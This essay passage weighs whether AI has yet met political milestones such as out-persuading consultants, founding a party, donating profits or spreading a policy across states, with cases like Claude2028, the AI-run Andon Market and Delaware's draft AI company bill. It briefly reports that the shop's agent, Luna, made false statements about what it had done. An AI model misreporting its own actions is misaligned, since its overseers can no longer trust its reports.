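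Participants in all these surveys had a reason to pay attention, usually payment. The median conversation in the debater experiments lasted 14 minutes, and few voters will give a campaign that much time. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the Science and Nature papers, notes that the average persuasive effect of a US campaign is "often zero", even though people respond to political information when they receive it.

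The effects also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who responded, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. That left the AI 1.5 points ahead. A conversation might matter in the last week of a campaign but probably not in the spring.

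Changing someone's opinion may not change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI's effects on attitudes did not correlate with its effects on behaviour such as signing petitions and donating.

These problems don't disqualify a result under milestone #3, which requires only a higher score in a test, but they do limit how much reaching the milestone would mean. Campaigns already pay consultants for messages that have the same problems.

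### Where the campaign money goes

That leaves the indirect sign Sanders and Schneier suggested, which is campaign money moving to AI-based consultancies. In October 2026 they published the data needed to check it. *How American Political Campaigns Are Using AI* found that 523 federal candidates and campaigns had paid AI vendors at least $17 million since 2020.

Higher Ground Labs cited an estimate of more than $10 billion for political advertising in the 2024 election alone. Six years of disclosed AI spending comes to less than a fifth of one percent of that. More than a quarter of the AI spending, $4.7 million, went to the automated texting company AmplifAI in the 2022 cycle, which ended just before ChatGPT's release. Spending on AmplifAI has since tapered off.

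Payments to the best-known AI companies are smaller still. At least 80 federal campaigns and committees have paid OpenAI since 2024, but only about $50,000 in total. At least 65 paid Anthropic in 2026, up from almost none before. The largest payments tend to go to companies that help campaigns contact voters. Democrats' spending on Daisychain, a texting platform, rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to $300,000 in the 2026 cycle, with more than half of that from one Senate campaign in Michigan. The Republican National Committee has spent a six-figure sum on Campaign Nucleus. Schneier and Sanders examined four states and could confidently trace only $92,000 in spending to generative AI vendors since 2022, although the 2026 total was already about ten times the 2024 total.

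A payment shows that a campaign bought a tool, but rarely how the campaign used it. Campaigns mostly list their OpenAI payments as office expenses, subscriptions or research. A payment to a texting platform doesn't show whether a person or an AI wrote the texts, let alone whether they did better than a consultant's version in a test.

The disclosures also omit AI spending by consultants, media firms and other vendors, who Schneier and Sanders think probably account for most of the use. They cite Wesleyan Media Project data showing at least 164 political ads with AI-generated media in the 2026 cycle, backed by at least $80 million in ad spending. Yet disclosed payments to the image generator Midjourney and the voice generator ElevenLabs total about $3,000.

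Consultants have taken up AI quickly. The American Association of Political Consultants (2026) found that nearly six in ten of its members use it daily, up sharply from 2025, though the survey has a margin of error of 6.7 points. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) puts the figure at 64 percent for Republican consultants and 49 percent for Democrats. FiftyPlusOne, an election blog, reports that only 15 percent called generating creative content a valuable use, so consultants don't seem to value AI chiefly for writing ads.

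The migration that Sanders and Schneier described is therefore not visible, but it was probably the wrong sign to look for. If AI writes better messages, existing consultants can use it and charge the same fees as before. Their use of it also makes the milestone's comparison between AI and consultants harder, since a consultant's recommendation in 2026 may well have started as an AI's draft.

Milestone #3 has been met in a weaker form. GPT-4 outscored consultants in a message test within months of the essay, but its clear wins were on positions those consultants would not have recommended. The full version has almost certainly happened in private by now, because campaigns run many tests, and if AI and consultants are about equally good, an AI's draft should win roughly half of the tests between them. For the same reason, one such win would mean little. A consistent lead over consultants writing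 for their own side would be stronger evidence, but nobody has published that.

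## AI as founder of a party, donor and lobbyist

The first three milestones require an AI only to write something. Milestones #4 to #6 also require it to act, by founding a party, earning money and donating it, or getting a policy adopted in several places. It is harder to tell whether an AI has done any of these, because humans are nearly always involved.

*Six Ways That AI Could Change Politics* allows for intermediaries, so whether an AI originated a donation depends much more on who made the choices than on who signed. An AI agent that picks a state senate candidate, decides to donate $500 and makes the payment has originated the donation. It has still originated the donation if it hires a lawyer to file the paperwork, because the lawyer is an intermediary. But if a lobbyist has already picked the candidate and asks the AI to fill in the form, the AI is only a tool.

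### Milestone #4: a party founded by an AI

Milestone #4 requires an AI-created party to get human candidates elected on its own platform. Sanders and Schneier did not specify the level of government, so a couple of town council seats would probably count.

The Danish Synthetic Party of 2022 produced a platform but got no further. An artists' collective called Computer Lars founded the party and built a chatbot, Leader Lars, as its figurehead. The chatbot drew on the programmes of past Danish parties and discussed policy with people on Discord, a chat platform. One resulting proposal was a universal basic income of 100,000 kroner a month, more than twice the average Danish wage. The party needed about 20,000 signatures to get on the ballot that November, but a few weeks before the election it had about a dozen.

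Humans founded this party and chose the chatbot's training material, so it is doubtful that an AI created it. Persuading 20,000 people to sign for the party is also harder than writing its platform, which any current chatbot can do in a minute.

Japan's Team Mirai has won elections, but its founder is a human, the AI engineer and novelist Takahiro Anno. He started the party in May 2025 and won a seat in the upper house of parliament that July. In February 2026 the party won 11 of the 465 seats in the lower house. Schneier (2026), in *Rewiring Democracy Series on The Renovator*, calls it a "digital democracy party". The public can discuss its manifesto with a chatbot that turns their suggestions into proposed edits, and people at the party decide which edits to accept. The AI is therefore a tool for consulting voters, though the platform would arguably be the AI's own if the party let it make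 those decisions.

Another Japanese party, the Path to Rebirth, announced in September 2025 that an AI would become its leader after its human founder stepped down. The party had won none of the seats it contested in that year's Tokyo and national elections.

Milestone #4 has very probably not been met, since no such election win is known and one would be public. None of these cases counts as "met in a weaker form" either, because the party with an AI's platform never reached a ballot and the party with seats has a human founder.

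### AI candidates

Sanders and Schneier excluded the idea of an AI running for office itself as implausible. So far, those on the ballot have been humans who promised to defer to an AI, such as the candidate who came fourth in Cheyenne in 2024. In that year's British general election, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton as "AI Steve", with a chatbot that collected policy ideas from residents, and received 179 votes.

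The AI made more of the choices in Claude2028, a mock campaign for the US presidency. It began when Jenny Nicholson, a former advertising creative, joked to Anthropic's Claude about printing a "Claude for President" sticker. According to The New World's *The AI candidate running for the White House*, Claude had drafted campaign principles and built a website within an hour, without her involvement. It then answered its own email, pitched the story to journalists it had researched, and gathered about 40 people on Discord. It also came out in favour of abortion rights and gun control after people asked about them.

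The campaign can't succeed, since the US constitution requires a president to be a natural-born citizen, but it does show that the early stages of a party would now take little human labour. It's hard to say whether the AI has "its own platform". The AI wrote the policies and chose when to publish them, but Nicholson sets up her AI agents with instructions that reflect her broadly liberal principles, and The New World concluded that the values in the platform were clearly hers. A different owner would probably have got a different platform.

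### Milestone #5: making a profit

Andon Market, a gift shop that opened in San Francisco in April 2026, is the best-documented attempt to make the profit that milestone #5 requires. Andon Labs, a safety start-up, signed a three-year lease and instructed an AI agent called Luna to run a profitable shop there. Luna could go online and had a company card and a budget of $100,000. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026).

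The shop has not made a profit. Schäfer reported in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* in September 2026 that just under $62,000 of the budget remained after about four months. The shop had taken about $25,000 from 800 sales, but Luna's use of Anthropic's models alone had cost about $26,000, before stock, rent and staff.

Some of the mistakes were basic. Luna priced a book at $48 when the label underneath gave the regular price as $25. Its original plan was to have no price tags, so that customers would have to ask it for each price by phone, but the staff overruled it. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, adds that Luna made false statements about what it had done and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan.

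Luna is also less autonomous than "AI-run" suggests. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna gave warnings and arranged training for months. It had written an attendance policy but lost track of it. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up the policy, and humans reviewed and carried out the recommendation. Felix Carson, who works in the shop, told IEEE Spectrum that "it's almost like I'm running the store" (quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*, 2026).

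In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Luna described itself as the shop's owner but later said that Andon Labs fully owned the shop. The second answer matters for a donation because any profit would belong to Andon Labs, which would also decide whether Luna could give it away. Luna also said that major decisions needed sign-off, and that a human adviser had told it to stop deferring so many of the smaller ones.

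One shop is weak evidence about what AI agents could earn, and stronger models than Sonnet 4.6 now exist. Andon Labs also has a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) described its first two weeks, but a busy café can still lose money. In September Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, a platform that lets other people hand a business over to agents, so many more attempts will probably follow.

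Truth Terminal, a bot on the social network X, acquired much more wealth than Luna without running a business. Andy Ayrey, a developer in New Zealand, created it, and in July 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. That October an anonymous user launched a cryptocurrency, Goatseus Maximus, based on a theme in the bot's posts. People sent some of the coins to the bot, which promoted the currency, and the bot's holdings were soon worth more than $1 million on paper. The coin later lost most of its value.

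The coins were gifts, and Ayrey controlled the wallet and reviewed the bot's posts. Those posts did help to raise the price, so a generous reader could still call the gain profit. The bot has made no known political contributions. Claude2028 has a campaign but no money, because Nicholson chose not to give it access to payments. It would not be difficult to give one AI both a campaign and money.

### Who may give money to a campaign

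US law leaves some room for an AI donor. Federal law lets US citizens, permanent residents, political action committees (PACs) and party committees give to candidates for federal office. Corporations and unions may not, but since 2010 they have been able to fund super PACs, which spend money on elections independently of the candidates. Some states also let corporations give directly to candidates for state office.

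The Federal Election Campaign Act defines a "person" as an individual, a corporation, a partnership or another group of people, which leaves out software. Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 went further and passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. Each law also denies it to things such as animals and parts of the environment, such as bodies of water.

These laws mean that an AI cannot own money or be the legal donor, but they don't stop a human from owning the account and letting an AI decide which candidates to support. The human would be the donor on paper, within the usual limits, and the public record would not show that an AI had made the choice.

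Super PACs funded by AI companies or their executives do not count towards this milestone. Leading the Future, for example, has received money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The money comes from selling or investing in AI, but people earned it and decide how to spend it.

### Delaware's draft AI company

A draft bill in Delaware would bring an AI closer to being a donor in its own right. The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), dated 2 June, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), which an AI agent would manage "without routine human supervision". Each AIC would have a single member, either a human or a Delaware business, who would provide the capital and own the profits. The company could sue and be sued in its own name.

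The draft contains no clause on political spending. It lets an AIC pursue any lawful purpose except banking, whether or not for profit, and do whatever is "necessary or convenient" within its stated purpose. That wording could cover a company whose stated purpose includes political advocacy. However, AICs could operate only inside a supervised trial, or "sandbox". A state committee would have to approve each company, could exempt it only from rules listed in its application, and could shut it down if it strayed from its purpose. The company could test its product only on organisations, for up to 24 months.

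Federal election law would still apply and might treat the human as the donor. When a limited liability company has a single human owner and does not pay tax as a corporation, federal rules attribute its political contributions to that owner. An AIC with one human member looks similar, though no regulator has had to decide this. If regulators treated it as a corporation instead, it could fund a super PAC but could not give to a federal candidate.

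The draft could make an AI's role easier to prove, but not necessarily to the public. The AI manager would have to document every action in a signed record, which is the evidence needed to show that milestone #5 has been met. But records that a company submits to the state's regulators would be exempt from public disclosure. Quinn (2026) also raises this problem in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*.

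The main argument for the bill is that AI agents will do business regardless, and that a legal identity gives courts something to hold responsible. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, warn that this business will otherwise move offshore. Both have an interest in the outcome. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state and would chair the committee, and John Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing the framework. Corporate taxes and fees already provide about a third of the state's revenue.

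Critics have focused on liability. An AIC's member would not normally be liable for what the AI does if the company has enough capital. The exceptions are fraud, wilful lawbreaking and business that the member knew or should have known was outside the company's purpose. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, considers this protection too generous, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). On 26 October James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents and warned that his inquiry could lead to federal limits on state AI initiatives. As of 19 November, the bill had not been introduced in the legislature, but it probably will be in 2027. It would need a three-fifths majority in each chamber.

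Milestone #5 is not known to have been met, even in a weaker form. It no longer looks hard to meet, because an agent with access to a brokerage account could put its owner's seed money into government bonds and donate the interest to a candidate of its choice, which would satisfy a lenient reading of "profit". But people seem to lack a motive to set this up, since anyone who wants to influence an election can donate directly. The first case may well be a stunt, like much of the early AI legislation. People who stage stunts publicise them, so the lack of reports is slightly stronger evidence that the milestone hasn't been met than it would be if the only likely AI donors were secretive.

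### Milestone #6: the same policy in many places

Milestone #6 relies on success in several jurisdictions to show that an AI was responsible, and a simple calculation shows why this is appealing. Suppose that a bill has a 10 percent chance of passing in each of ten states, and that each state decides independently. The chance that at least one state passes it is about 65 percent, so a single success is no surprise. The chance that five or more pass it is

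$$\sum_{k=5}^{10}\binom{10}{k}(0.1)^k(0.9)^{10-k}\approx 0.0016,$$

or about 0.16 percent. Someone who saw five states pass the bill could reasonably conclude that something connected them.

That something could be a national scandal rather than an AI or a campaign. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a scandal that makes the bill popular. Each state has a 40 percent chance of passing the bill if the scandal happens and a 2.5 percent chance if it doesn't. The average is still 10 percent per state, but the chance that five or more states pass the bill rises to about 7 percent, roughly 45 times what it was before. In practice, states react to the same news and copy one another's laws.

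Human lobbies also routinely promote near-identical bills. In 2019, USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity found that legislators had copied more than 10,000 bills almost entirely from model legislation over eight years. More than 2,100 of them became law. Interest groups wrote that model legislation before ChatGPT existed, so a wave of near-identical US laws is poor evidence that an AI was involved.

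The AI's own records would be better evidence if they showed that it had chosen the states, the arguments and the legislators to approach. An experiment could also help. Suppose an AI campaigned for a bill in ten states picked at random from twenty, and five of those ten passed it while none of the other ten did. If the AI made no difference, the chance of all five falling in its group would be under 2 percent. A national scandal would not explain the pattern because it would affect both groups. Lobbyists are unlikely to run this experiment because they would have to leave half the states alone.

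The closest real cases are reviews of state regulations. Ohio has used an AI tool since 2020 to find outdated and redundant passages in its administrative code. In July 2025, Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, ordered a review that uses AI agents to look for rules the state could cut. Both reviews aim to reduce regulation, and "relieving a market regulation" is one of the goals that Sanders and Schneier imagined humans giving to an AI. But each state's leaders chose the goal and adopted their own tool, and officials decide which rules to remove. No single AI coordinated the two efforts or persuaded anyone to take part. The CiviClick campaign against gas-appliance rules was closer to lobbying, but humans ran it, and it concerned a single air-quality district.

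The verdict on milestone #6 is "cannot be told". Probably no AI has run a whole campaign across several states. Luna had not managed to get a permit for its shop's awning and sign, according to Schäfer. It is harder to judge a case where a human lobbyist asks an AI which states to target, what the bill should contain and how to argue for it, and then follows the advice. If the bill passes in five states, the AI may have made most of the important choices, and the lobbyist may not know whether the campaign would have succeeded without it.
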